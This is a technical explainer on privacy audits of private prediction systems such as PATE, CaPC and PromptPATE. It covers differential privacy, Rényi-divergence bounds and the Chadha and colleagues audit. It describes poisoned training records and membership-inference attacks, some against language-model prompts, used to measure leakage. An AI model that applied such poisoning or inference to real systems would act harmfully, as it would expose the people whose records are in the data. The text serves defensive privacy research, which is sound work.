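# Poisoning Attacks on Natural Queries in Privacy Audits, and Why Weak Attacks Make Systems Look Safer Than They Are

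## What is a privacy audit, and what are natural queries?

A privacy audit is an experiment that attacks a machine-learning system to find out how much it reveals about individual records in its training data. Models trained on medical notes, private messages or bank transactions can memorise parts of them, and outsiders can sometimes recover those parts by querying the model. Designers limit the leakage by adding random noise at some stage of the process, and they can often prove an upper limit on how much the system could still leak. An auditor plants a record, tries to detect it in the system's output, and uses the success rate to calculate a lower limit on the leakage.

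Earlier audits in machine learning dealt with private training, where the operator releases a finished model. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) built the first audit for private prediction, where the operator keeps the models secret and releases only noisy answers to questions. They measured much less leakage with ordinary questions than with questions chosen by an attacker, but it remains unsettled how much of that difference is real protection.

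### Differential privacy

The proofs rest on a definition called differential privacy (DP). Let $M$ be a noisy procedure, which may train a model or answer a list of questions. Two training sets $D$ and $D'$ are neighbouring datasets if they differ in one record. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

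Adding or removing one record can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from the small term $\delta$, which allows for rare failures. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, advise keeping $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records. Because the inequality covers every pair of datasets and every outcome, it holds even against an attacker who knows all the other records and has unlimited computing power.

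Comparisons of epsilon values need to account for what counts as a difference of one record. Some papers define neighbouring datasets as differing by one added or removed record, others by one replaced record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so Ponomareva and colleagues treat the same epsilon as a roughly twice as strong guarantee under the replacement definition. A guarantee for single records is also weaker than it seems for a person who contributed fifty of them.

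The size of epsilon is easiest to judge by how much an attacker's beliefs can change. Ignoring $\delta$, seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds that a given person is in the data by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is about 2.7, so a 10% suspicion can rise to at most about 23%. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is nearly 3,000, and the same suspicion can rise to 99.7%. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines makes a similar calculation for $\varepsilon = 7$ and observes that real deployments with such large values are fairly common.

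Ponomareva and colleagues call a guarantee strong up to an epsilon of 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak or empty above that. They took the tiers from an earlier guide, *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), which described the target of 10 as "currently undocumented but still widely used". An epsilon of 10 can be called reasonable even though it permits near-certainty, because that is the worst case the definition allows, and known attacks on real systems usually do much less well. The purpose of an audit is to measure how well attacks do.

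### Upper bounds, lower bounds and weak attacks

A proof of differential privacy puts an upper bound on a system's true epsilon, while an audit attacks the system to find a lower bound. If the attack succeeds often enough, the true epsilon can't be smaller than that bound.

The usual attack is membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular record was in the training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this alone can do harm: taking part in a medical trial may reveal a diagnosis. Membership is also the least an attacker could learn about a record, since it is a single yes or no. Anyone who can reconstruct a record from a model's output can also tell that it was in the training data, so auditors generally treat membership inference as a more sensitive test than reconstruction.

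Typically the attacker computes a score from the system's output and answers "member" when the score passes some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members correctly called members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members wrongly called members. Put "the attacker answers member" in place of $S$ in the definition, and differential privacy becomes a limit on the attack:

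$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta .$$

If the attacker may raise only one false alarm in 10,000, an epsilon of 1 caps the true-positive rate at about 0.03%, while an epsilon of 8 lets it reach 30%. An auditor turns the inequality round:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) outlines the classic form of audit. The auditor picks two neighbouring datasets, which are identical except that one has an extra record, runs the procedure many times on each, and looks for differences in the outputs. Suppose the attack detects the extra record in 50% of the runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 5% of the runs that don't. The ratio of these rates is 10, so epsilon is at least ln 10, or about 2.3, less a margin for sampling error.

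Suppose a second auditor tests the same system with a weaker attack, which has a true-positive rate of 10% at the same false-positive rate of 5%. The ratio is now 2, and the lower bound on epsilon drops to 0.69 even though the system hasn't changed. That value falls in the tier of strong guarantees, so a reader who mistook it for the system's actual epsilon would be reassured only because the attack was weak.

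Ponomareva and colleagues write out the reason as a formula. With $\delta$ set aside, the true epsilon is

$$\sup_{D, D'} \; \sup_{s} \; \sup_{\tau} \; \log \frac{\Pr[s(M(D')) \ge \tau]}{\Pr[s(M(D)) \ge \tau]},$$

the largest value over every pair of neighbouring datasets, every scoring rule $s$ and every threshold $\tau$. An auditor tries a few of each. A bad choice of any of them pulls the result down, and no choice can push it above the true value, except through sampling error. For classic auditing, some pair of datasets exists on which enough runs would bring the lower bound up to the true epsilon. The auditor still has to find that pair.

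A high lower bound from an audit is therefore more conclusive than a low one, because it shows that the system leaks at least that much. If the lower bound exceeds the proved upper bound, there is a mistake in the proof or in the code. If it comes close to the upper bound, the audit is tight, and neither the proof nor the attack leaves much room for improvement. If it is far below the upper bound, the proof may be pessimistic or the attack may be weak, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Repeated failure by capable attackers is some evidence that the system leaks little, though how much depends on how hard they tried.

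*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-tested five defences that had no formal proof and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by an order of magnitude. This was partly because those evaluations used old or badly adapted attacks, and partly because they averaged results across records. To show the problem with averaging, the paper describes a deliberately absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person's record is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. Over a test set of $|D|$ records, the attacker's true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by no more than $1/|D|$, so the defence looks safer as the test set grows, even though that person has no privacy.

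Audits of differential privacy avoid the averaging by focusing on the records most likely to leak. Often the auditor creates such a record, called a canary, and plants it in the dataset. Designing a good canary is difficult, however, and a weak one leads to a bound that Ponomareva and colleagues call "loose and uninformative".

### Private prediction, step by step

Most work on private machine learning protects the training process. The operator adds noise while the model learns, which uses the whole privacy budget at that stage, and can then publish the model or answer any number of questions with it. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) formalised an alternative for cases where users need answers but not the model, as in much of medical diagnosis. Users reach the model only through an interface, and the privacy guarantee applies to the sequence of answers they receive.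 The models behind the interface need no protection of their own as long as they stay secret, but every answer uses up some of the privacy budget.

The best-known system of this type is PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, from Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. It works as follows:

1. The operator splits the private data into parts that do not overlap.
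2. On each part the operator trains a separate model, called a teacher, by any ordinary method and without noise.
3. When a question arrives, for instance an image to classify, every teacher votes for one label, and the operator counts the votes.
4. The operator adds random noise to each count.
5. The interface releases the label with the highest noisy count and nothing else.

The original version drew its noise from the Laplace distribution. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, switched to Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often. If $n_i(x)$ is the number of teachers that vote for label $i$ on question $x$, the released answer is

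$$\arg\max_i \left\{ n_i(x) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) \right\},$$

with a fresh draw of noise for each label. This last step goes by the name of noisy argmax.

Splitting the data protects each record because a record can influence only one teacher, and that teacher has one vote. Changing the record therefore shifts at most two of the counts, each by at most one. The closer the vote, the more likely this shift is to change the answer. For example, 250 teachers might sort film reviews into positive and negative, with noise of standard deviation 40 added to each count. If 240 of them vote "positive", the noise reverses the result about twice in 100,000 releases, and moving one vote to "negative" raises this to about three in 100,000. If the teachers split 125 to 125, moving one vote to "positive" raises that label's chance of winning from 50% to 51.4%. An answer reveals less about any one record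 when the teachers agree, so in 2018 Papernot and colleagues had the system decline questions on which the teachers disagree.

Chadha and colleagues fit PATE and three related methods into one general procedure: partition the data, build a teacher from each part, choose which teachers vote on a given question, count the votes, add noise, and release the winning answer. In CaPC, the parts are the datasets of separate institutions. In PromptPATE, each teacher is a language model with a few private examples in its prompt. Private-kNN divides the data furthest, treating each training record as a teacher that votes for its own label, and only the records nearest to the question vote. Other researchers have extended private prediction to text generation, where the budget problem grows severe because a generated passage amounts to hundreds of releases (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026, *PAC-Private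 Autoregressive Generation*).

### Why the operator often chooses the questions

Even for plain classification, the privacy loss adds up quickly. In the 2016 experiments, each answer satisfied differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.1. Under a simpler analysis, the total epsilon was about 5.8 for 100 answers about handwritten digits and about 26 for 1,000 answers about photographed house numbers. Papernot and colleagues reduced these totals to 2.04 and 8.19 with an analysis that counts less privacy loss when the teachers agree, but a service that answers the public indefinitely would eventually exceed any limit on the total.

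Their remedy was to train a student model. The operator takes unlabelled data that is not sensitive, has the teachers label a fixed number of examples through the noisy vote, and trains the student on the result. The operator then deploys the student in place of the teachers. Users can query it without limit, or even inspect its parameters, with no further loss of privacy, because it learned about the private data only through those few noisy labels. The student may well leak as much about a private record as the labels do, but it cannot leak more.

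When the teachers' labels are used to train a student, only the operator chooses which queries the teachers answer. The operator has good reason to choose ordinary ones, because a small budget allows few labels and the student needs examples that resemble the inputs it will later handle. An attacker may have added a record to the private data and may see every released label, but can't choose the queries.

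### Natural and adversarial queries

This division of roles explains the two kinds of question in the audit by Chadha and colleagues. A natural query comes from the ordinary data distribution, such as an unaltered picture of a handwritten 7 from a standard test set. The experiments used test sets to stand in for everyday questions. An adversarial query is chosen by the attacker to reveal as much as possible. In every case they studied, the attacker repeated a single question. For example, the auditor adds a picture of a 7 with the label "1" to one teacher's training data, then repeatedly asks the system to classify that picture.

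Repetition works because the system adds fresh noise each time while the votes stay the same. In the film-review example, the attacker learns almost nothing from one answer to the evenly split question. Over 1,000 answers, the moved vote raises the expected number of "positive" results from 500 to 514, while chance shifts the count by about 16 in either direction. The attacker can then begin to tell whether the vote moved, and more answers would make the difference clearer. An operator can block this method by storing the first answer and returning it whenever the question recurs.

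The attack is much harder with a thousand different natural queries. The planted record has to change its teacher's vote on many queries that are barely related to it, and the votes on those queries have to be close enough for one teacher to matter. For example, mislabeling one picture of a 7 may not change how the same teacher labels a 3. The low leakage that an audit finds on natural queries therefore depends heavily on how effective a record the auditor built.

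### Two uses of poison

A poisoned record is a training record that an attacker or auditor has crafted, such as the mislabelled 7. Researchers use poisoned records in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both combine poisoning with membership inference.

In an audit like that of Chadha and colleagues, the attacker tries to detect the presence of the poisoned record $p$ itself, so the two training sets are $D$ and $D \cup \{p\}$. The auditor invented $p$, so detecting it reveals nobody's secret. The audit aims to find out how strongly any single record could affect the output, and an invented record can be much easier to detect than a real one.

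Tramèr and colleagues study an attacker who adds a set of poisoned records $P$ to the training data to help determine whether another person's record $z$ was also included. The two possible training sets are $D \cup P$ and $D \cup P \cup \{z\}$. Because both contain $P$, detecting the poison doesn't reveal whether $z$ was included. The poison helps the attacker only if it makes the model react more strongly to $z$. Simply adding copies of $z$ would backfire, because the model would then learn $z$ in either case.

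Differential privacy limits both attacks, because in each the two training sets differ in one record, and the definition covers every such pair, poisoned or not. To expose a bystander, an attacker's poison has to increase the influence of a record that the attacker did not write, whereas in an audit on natural queries, the poisoned record has to change one teacher's behaviour on its own, across a wide range of questions that the attacker did not choose.

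### The question left open

Chadha and colleagues had no record of that kind for PATE. Natural queries lowered the measured leakage in all four systems they audited, and they suggested that proofs which assume natural queries might establish tighter guarantees. But they added that "this could also be the result of weak attacks", and called for poisoned records that can affect many natural queries together. Both explanations are plausible. Teachers agree on most natural queries, and answers on which they agree leak less, whatever the attacker plants. But a poisoned record such as a mislabeled image may also do little to change a teacher's answers about other images, in which case a better record would raise the measured leakage again.

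## How is leakage measured over many ordinary queries?

A single answer from a private prediction system reveals very little about any one record, so an audit has to add up the leakage over the hundreds or thousands of answers that the system releases. For one release with few possible outcomes, the auditor can simply count how often the output falls in a set $O$ that suggests the extra record is present. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities of that event under the two neighbouring datasets, and let $\ell$ and $u$ mark the lower and upper ends of a confidence interval for each. The lower bound is

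$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = \max\left\{ \ln\frac{p_1^{\ell} - \delta}{p_0^{u}}, \; \ln\frac{p_0^{\ell} - \delta}{p_1^{u}} \right\}.$$

This is the earlier formula for epsilon, adjusted to account for sampling error. Chadha and colleagues omit the logarithm in their printed version. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) likewise includes a stated confidence for the lower bound in its general definition of auditing.

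Counting does not work for long sequences of answers, because $n$ queries with $C$ possible labels have $C^n$ possible sequences. Chadha and colleagues sent 1,000 queries to systems that sort images into ten classes, so there were $10^{1000}$ possible sequences. Hardly any sequence would appear twice, and the auditor has no obvious way to tell which ones belong in $O$. The researchers therefore audited each query separately, which left them with 1,000 small results to combine.

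The audit needs a measure of leakage whose total over independent releases equals the sum of its parts, and epsilon does not have this property. Adding upper bounds is safe, so if each of 100 answers has an epsilon of at most 0.1, the total is at most 10. But the true total is usually smaller, because the leakage reaches 10 only when all 100 answers point the same way, and $\delta$ allows us to disregard such unlikely events. Suppose each answer is a yes or no that gives the truth about a record 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to an epsilon of 0.1. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the epsilon of the whole series is about 4.3. An auditor who measured 0.1 for each answer and added the results would report a "lower bound" of 10, more than twice the true value.

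### Rényi divergence

The measure that Chadha and colleagues used is the Rényi divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ and an order $\alpha > 1$, it is

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_x Q(x) \left( \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the system's output under the two datasets. The ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ measures how strongly an output $x$ points to one dataset over the other, and the formula averages the ratio's $\alpha$-th power. If the distributions are identical, the divergence is zero. A higher order $\alpha$ gives more weight to rare but very revealing outputs. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which epsilon limits when $\delta$ is zero. At order 2, the divergence equals $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$, where $\chi^2 = \sum_x (P(x) - Q(x))^2 / Q(x)$, so it grows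 roughly with the squares of small differences in probability.

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) defines privacy using the Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$. A procedure $M$ satisfies $(\alpha, \varepsilon_\alpha)$-Rényi DP (RDP) if $D_\alpha(M(D) \,\|\, M(D')) \le \varepsilon_\alpha$ for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$. The bound must hold in both orders, because $D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q)$ generally differs from $D_\alpha(Q \,\|\, P)$.

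For independent outputs, the divergences add exactly. The probability ratio of a pair of outputs is the product of the two separate ratios, the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove this for any number of outputs. They also prove the data-processing inequality, which states that processing the outputs cannot increase the divergence. According to *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019), every measure with both properties is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences of different orders.

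Mironov's composition theorem covers upper bounds more generally. If two releases have RDP bounds at the same order, their joint release satisfies the sum of the bounds, even if someone chooses the second query after seeing the first answer. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) formalizes the definition and this theorem in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the total, and adding lower bounds requires the exact equality, which needs independent answers.

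### The 2-cut audit

A membership inference attack gives a yes or no, whereas the Rényi divergence depends on the probability of every possible output. Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*, showed that yes-or-no tests can capture $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP completely but not Rényi divergence. In general no test with a fixed number of possible verdicts can. They defined the 2-cut as the part of the divergence that survives when an observer learns only whether the output fell in a set $O$:

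$$\overline{D}_\alpha^{\,2} = \sup_{O} \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \left[ \frac{p_1^{\alpha}}{p_2^{\alpha-1}} + \frac{(1 - p_1)^{\alpha}}{(1 - p_2)^{\alpha-1}} \right],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of an output in $O$ under the two datasets. Reducing the output to "in $O$" or "not in $O$" is a form of processing, so by the data-processing inequality the result can't exceed the full divergence. With only two labels, the cut loses nothing.

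For each query, the auditor chooses $O$, for example the single label that the poisoned record should make more likely. The auditor then simulates the system many times on each dataset, counts the answers in $O$, and puts a Clopper-Pearson interval around each of the two proportions. This kind of interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the smallest probability under which a count at least as high as the observed one would not be surprising, and its upper end is the largest under which a count at least as low would not be. Because it uses no large-sample approximation, it has at least the stated confidence for any number of trials. Chadha and colleagues insert the ends of the intervals into the formula so that each term comes out as small as possible:

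$$D_\alpha \ge \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \left[ \frac{(p_1^{\ell})^{\alpha}}{(p_2^{u})^{\alpha-1}} + \frac{(1 - p_1^{u})^{\alpha}}{(1 - p_2^{\ell})^{\alpha-1}} \right].$$

Finally they add the bounds over all queries, separately for each order $\alpha$.

They also tried three variants. The k-cut sorts outputs into $k$ groups instead of two, and with one group per label it recovers the whole divergence. However, it needs confidence intervals that hold for all the groups at once, and the available ones are only approximately valid. It also doesn't correspond to any single membership attack. The other two apply the bootstrap to the 2-cut and the k-cut. The auditor resamples the recorded trials many times, recalculates the divergence each time, and takes a low value from the results as the bound.

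The bootstrap fails when the true divergence is zero. Two finite samples from the same distribution almost never match, so the calculated divergence is positive and the audit reports leakage where there is none. For the tiny divergences of single queries, Chadha and colleagues estimated that a reliable bootstrap would take more than $10^{12}$ trials. On made-up vote counts, the variants sometimes gave tighter bounds than the 2-cut, especially at low orders. Chadha and colleagues used the 2-cut for their main results because it is always valid and corresponds to an attack someone could carry out. That was a sensible choice for natural queries, where a poisoned record often changes nothing and false positives would do the most damage.

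### Three yardsticks

An audit result is easier to interpret next to the most that an audit of the same votes could have found. For noisy argmax, we can calculate this without any trials. If label $i$ has $n_i$ votes and the noise on each count has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the system releases label $c$ is

$$\Pr[c] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \phi\!\left(\frac{x - n_c}{\sigma}\right) \prod_{i \ne c} \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - n_i}{\sigma}\right) dx,$$

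where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The variable $x$ runs over the possible noisy counts of label $c$. For each value, the formula multiplies its likelihood by the probability that every other noisy count is lower. Doing this for the votes before and after the poisoned record changes one of them gives two full sets of label probabilities, and their Rényi divergence is the exact divergence for those votes.

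The results of Chadha and colleagues thus come with three yardsticks, which should descend in size:

1. the proved bound, which limits the leakage mathematically;
2. the exact divergence for the vote counts of the attack;
3. the audit result, which the simulated attack achieved.

Papernot and colleagues proved two versions of the bound. The general version is calculated as if the system released all the noisy counts instead of only the winning label. With Gaussian noise, the leakage bound at order $\alpha$ is $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$ for a count that changes by one. A changed vote affects two counts, so the total is $\alpha/\sigma^2$ regardless of the votes. The data-dependent version uses the probability that the noise overturns the leading label, and it approaches zero as that probability does. Users of the method take the smaller of the two bounds.

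The table applies these formulas at order 2 to a system with 200 teachers, two labels, and noise with standard deviation 25 added to each vote count. In every row, one teacher switches its vote from the leading label to the other.

| Votes before → after | Chance of releasing the leading label | General bound | Data-dependent bound | Exact divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110–90 → 109–91 | 71.4% → 69.5% | 0.0032 | no improvement | 0.0018 |
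| 150–50 → 149–51 | 99.77% → 99.72% | 0.0032 | 0.0010 | 0.00007 |
| 200–0 → 199–1 | over 99.999998% in both | 0.0032 | about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ | about $10^{-9}$ |

The first row is a contested query, where the votes are close enough for a single teacher to matter. With two labels, the chance that the leader wins is $\Phi\big((n_1 - n_2)/(\sigma\sqrt{2})\big)$, which is 0.714 before the switch and 0.695 after. The exact divergence of 0.0018 is a little over half the general bound, because the released label shows which noisy count was higher but not by how much. Even a switch that produces a tie would leak only 0.0020. The contested query leaks nearly two million times as much as the unanimous one, so a few contested queries can account for almost all the leakage in a long sequence.

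A gap between the proved bound and the exact divergence points to loose analysis. On the 150–50 query, the data-dependent bound is about fourteen times the exact value, and no attack on those votes could close that gap. The cause is less clear for Private-kNN, where only a general bound was available, because part of the gap may arise from the experiment not using the worst possible votes.

A gap between the exact divergence and the audit result suggests a weak attack or weak statistics. Suppose the poisoned record switches its teacher's vote on the 110–90 query in only one training run out of ten. The leading label's chance then falls from 71.4% to 71.2%, instead of to 69.5% as it would if the vote switched in every run. This drop is a tenth as large, and because the divergence depends on the square of the drop, the leakage is about a hundred times smaller, at 0.00002. Chadha and colleagues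 attribute the gap they saw on natural queries to this kind of weak attack.

### A hundred million trials

Weak statistics can produce the same gap. Chadha and colleagues needed roughly $10^8$ trials per query to get a reasonable lower bound, because each answer leaks so little information.

So many trials are needed partly because of the formula. Ten thousand trials on each dataset would be enough to show that 71.4% and 69.5% are different probabilities. But the formula's first term assumes that $p_1$ is as low and $p_2$ as high as the intervals allow, while its second term assumes the reverse. Both can't be true at once, so the bound is valid but looser than necessary. On the 110–90 query with 95% intervals, the formula gives no positive lower bound from a million trials and about 0.0013 from a hundred million, against a true value of 0.0018. Using the smallest divergence compatible with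 both intervals as the bound would give about 0.0015 from a million trials.

The loss matters most for weak poison. At a flip rate of 10%, the formula returns zero on this query even after a hundred million trials, while the tighter calculation would recover about 0.000015 of the true 0.00002. So a result of zero on a natural query doesn't prove that the poisoned record had no effect. When the auditor adds up 1,000 bounds that each hold with 95% confidence, some of them will probably be too high. To guarantee 95% confidence in the total, without assuming anything about how the errors combine, the auditor would have to make each interval about twice as wide.

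No one can retrain 250 teachers a hundred million times. Instead, Chadha and colleagues trained sets of teachers a limited number of times and estimated two distributions for each query $q$. $P_q$ is the distribution of an ordinary teacher's vote, and $P'_q$ is that of a teacher whose training data includes the poisoned record. For PATE with $k$ teachers, they then drew the vote counts from a multinomial model, which treats the votes like independent rolls of a loaded die:

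$$H = \text{Mult}(k, P_q), \qquad H' = \text{Mult}(k-1, P_q) + \text{Mult}(1, P'_q).$$

Each trial now requires only a random draw of votes and a random draw of noise. The model for CaPC gives each teacher its own distribution, because each institution's data stays fixed. PromptPATE needs no such model because its language models ran at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable output, so the votes never varied.

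The confidence intervals cover the sampling error of the simulated trials but not errors in the model. If the auditor estimates $P'_q$ from 100 trained teachers, a flip rate of half a percent will often be estimated as zero. Chance differences between the two estimates can also make a small effect appear where none exists. For PATE and CaPC, the audit results are lower bounds on the leakage of the simulated system. They apply to the real system only as far as the estimated votes are accurate.

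### When all the answers come from the same teachers

The simulation also draws new votes for every query, as if each query had its own set of teachers. In a real system, the operator trains the teachers once and the same teachers answer every query, so randomness in training can affect many answers at once. Whether the sum of the per-query bounds is a lower bound for the whole sequence depends on how much randomness the answers share.

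If the data completely determines the votes, as in PromptPATE, the noise is the only source of randomness. The system draws new noise for each answer, so the answers are independent and the sum is valid.

In PATE, the votes also depend on the operator's random split of the data and on chance in training. Suppose an attacker repeats one question 1,000 times. Each of 200 teachers votes for the first label with probability 55%, except that the poisoned teacher always votes for the second. With noise of 25 as before, auditing one answer at a time gives an order-2 divergence of about 0.0005 per answer, which adds up to 0.48 over all 1,000. But with a single set of teachers, every answer depends on the same vote count. Even an attacker who learned that count exactly would gain little, because it typically varies by about seven votes from one training run to the next, while the poison lowers it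 by about half a vote on average. The divergence between the count's distributions with and without the poison is 0.006. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence for 1,000 noisy answers based on the count can't exceed that, so the sum overstates the leakage by a factor of about eighty.

An attacker who knew how every other teacher votes would be stronger. With votes fixed at 110–90 and one of them switched, the leakage over 1,000 answers could reach about 1.9. The 0.48 figure therefore doesn't describe either attacker's situation.

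Shared teachers can also make the sum too small. Take 1,000 different questions, all with votes of 110–90, and a poisoned record that switches its teacher's vote on all of them in one training run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Adding the divergences of the single answers gives 0.019. For the sequence as a whole, the order-2 divergence is

$$\ln\left(1 + 0.1^2\left[(1 + \chi^2)^{1000} - 1\right]\right) \approx 0.053,$$

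with $\chi^2 \approx 0.0019$ for a single switched vote. The sum misses nearly two thirds of the leakage because it ignores the fact that the switched votes occur together. A poisoned record that can change many answers at once, which is what Chadha and colleagues hoped others would find, might well behave like this.

Adding results query by query probably overstates leakage most for repeated questions, where every answer depends on the same votes, and less for natural queries, where the random effects of training partly differ from one question to the next. For PATE, this could exaggerate how much more the repeated questions leak than natural queries do. It doesn't affect the proved upper bounds, because they hold for any fixed set of votes, and van Erven and Harremoës show that averaging over cases, here the possible training runs, can't raise the divergence above its largest value in a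 single case.

An auditor could avoid the problem by having one simulated set of teachers answer all the queries in each trial, then reducing the sequence of answers to one score, such as the number of answers that match the poison's intended effect. The auditor can apply the 2-cut to that score without assuming independence or handling each of the $10^{1000}$ possible sequences individually. However, the simulation must reproduce how votes on different queries vary together, which a separate multinomial model for each query cannot do.

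Newer methods could learn a suitable score. Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, train a neural network to estimate the Rényi divergence directly from output samples, though they applied it to private training and only at orders up to 2. Sreekumar and Kato (2025), in *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via Variational Expression*, prove that the sampling error of such estimators shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. At that rate, an error of 0.0018 requires roughly 300,000 samples, before allowing for constant factors. These methods are therefore better suited to measuring the accumulated leakage of a long sequence of answers than that of a single answer.

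### Why the plotted epsilons are not lower bounds

Chadha and colleagues present their main results as epsilon values at $\delta = 10^{-6}$, which are more familiar than Rényi divergences. They use a conversion rule from Balle and colleagues: a procedure that satisfies $(\alpha, \rho)$-RDP also satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP with

$$\varepsilon = \rho + \ln\frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha} - \frac{\ln\delta + \ln\alpha}{\alpha - 1}.$$

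The rule converts an upper bound on the divergence into an upper bound on epsilon, but it doesn't do the same for lower bounds. For example, a system that leaks nothing has $\rho = 0$ at every order, yet at order 10 the rule gives an epsilon of 1.17. Higher orders give a smaller epsilon, but it still isn't evidence of leakage. Chadha and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion is "not valid for audits", explain that they use it for ease of illustration, and give the unconverted results in an appendix.

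The converted values are still useful for comparisons within the study, because the same rule applies to all three yardsticks and a larger divergence at every order always gives a larger epsilon. However, the conversion can considerably shrink relative differences, so two bars in the plots may look closer than the divergences they represent. For 1,000 repetitions of the 110–90 query with the votes held fixed, the exact divergence converts to an epsilon of about 7.6, and the general bound to 10.2. Cutting the exact divergence to a quarter at every order would lower its epsilon only to about 3.5.

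## What did the audit of four private prediction systems find?

Chadha and colleagues audited PATE, CaPC, PromptPATE and Private-kNN with three attackers. Each attacker puts one record into the private data and tries to tell from the released labels whether that record is there.

- Nat-MIAQ adds an ordinary record with its correct label, then asks the system to classify that same record many times.
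- Pois-MIAQ does the same with a poisoned record, usually a mislabelled one.
- Pois-MINQ also adds a poisoned record, but sees only the answers to natural queries.

In these labels, MI stands for membership inference, AQ for adversarial queries and NQ for natural queries. The final version of the paper calls the same attackers Nat-AdvQ, Pois-AdvQ and Pois-NatQ. Pois-MINQ fits systems where the operator picks the questions used to train a student model. None of the three attackers combines a natural record with natural queries, which would be closest to the situation of an ordinary person in the data. That combination would add little to a search for the highest lower bound, because a poisoned record should be easier to detect than a natural one.

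For the attacks that repeat a question, Chadha and colleagues also tried many different questions and plotted the ones that leaked most. The total for Pois-MINQ covers all the natural queries, including easy ones. So even a poisoned record that changed its teacher's vote every time would score lower on natural queries than on the most revealing question asked 1,000 times.

### How a record gets a vote

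In PATE, the operator randomly divides the private records among the teachers. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) each have 60,000 training images and 250 teachers, so each teacher learns from 240 images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and 200 teachers, so each teacher learns from 250. Nat-MIAQ adds a test image with its correct label, while the two poisoning attackers add a test image with the label that the teachers produce second most often.

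The runner-up is a good choice of wrong label because moving a vote to it from the leader narrows the gap between them by two. Moving the vote to a label with no chance of winning narrows that gap by only one. This leaks about a quarter as much, since leakage is roughly proportional to the square of the change.

CaPC spreads the vote across organisations. *CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for groups, such as hospitals, that are not allowed to pool their patients' records. A hospital that is unsure about a case encrypts it and sends it to the others. Each runs its own model on the encrypted case, and a cryptographic protocol adds up the votes without revealing any single one. A semi-trusted party called the privacy guardian adds the noise, and only the hospital that asked learns the winning label.

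For the audit, the main difference from PATE is that each party's data stays fixed. Chadha and colleagues kept PATE's datasets, models, noise and number of teachers, so comparing the two systems isolates the effect of the random split.

Storing answers is a less practical defence against repeated questions in CaPC, because the hospitals can't read the questions and have no obvious way to recognise a repeat. Natural queries may also be riskier in CaPC, because a hospital asks for help with cases that are difficult for its own model, and the other models may well disagree about those more often than about a random test image.

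In PromptPATE, every teacher is the same language model with different private examples in its prompt, such as a film review labelled "positive". Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, first showed that such prompts leak information about their examples when unprotected. GPT-3 gave the correct label a much higher probability for the text in its prompt than for 50 other texts. Their attack, which used this difference, scored 0.84 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

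In the private version by Duan and colleagues, 200 teachers label public texts by a noisy vote, and the most useful labelled text becomes the example in a student prompt that anyone may see. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 labels, and the total epsilon stayed below 0.3. Duan and colleagues attribute the low epsilon to strong agreement among the teachers, possibly because they all share one underlying model. The audit used Mistral-7B with 200 prompts of one example each, and four datasets: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), AG News (the topic of news articles), DBpedia (the topic of encyclopedia extracts) and TREC (types of question).

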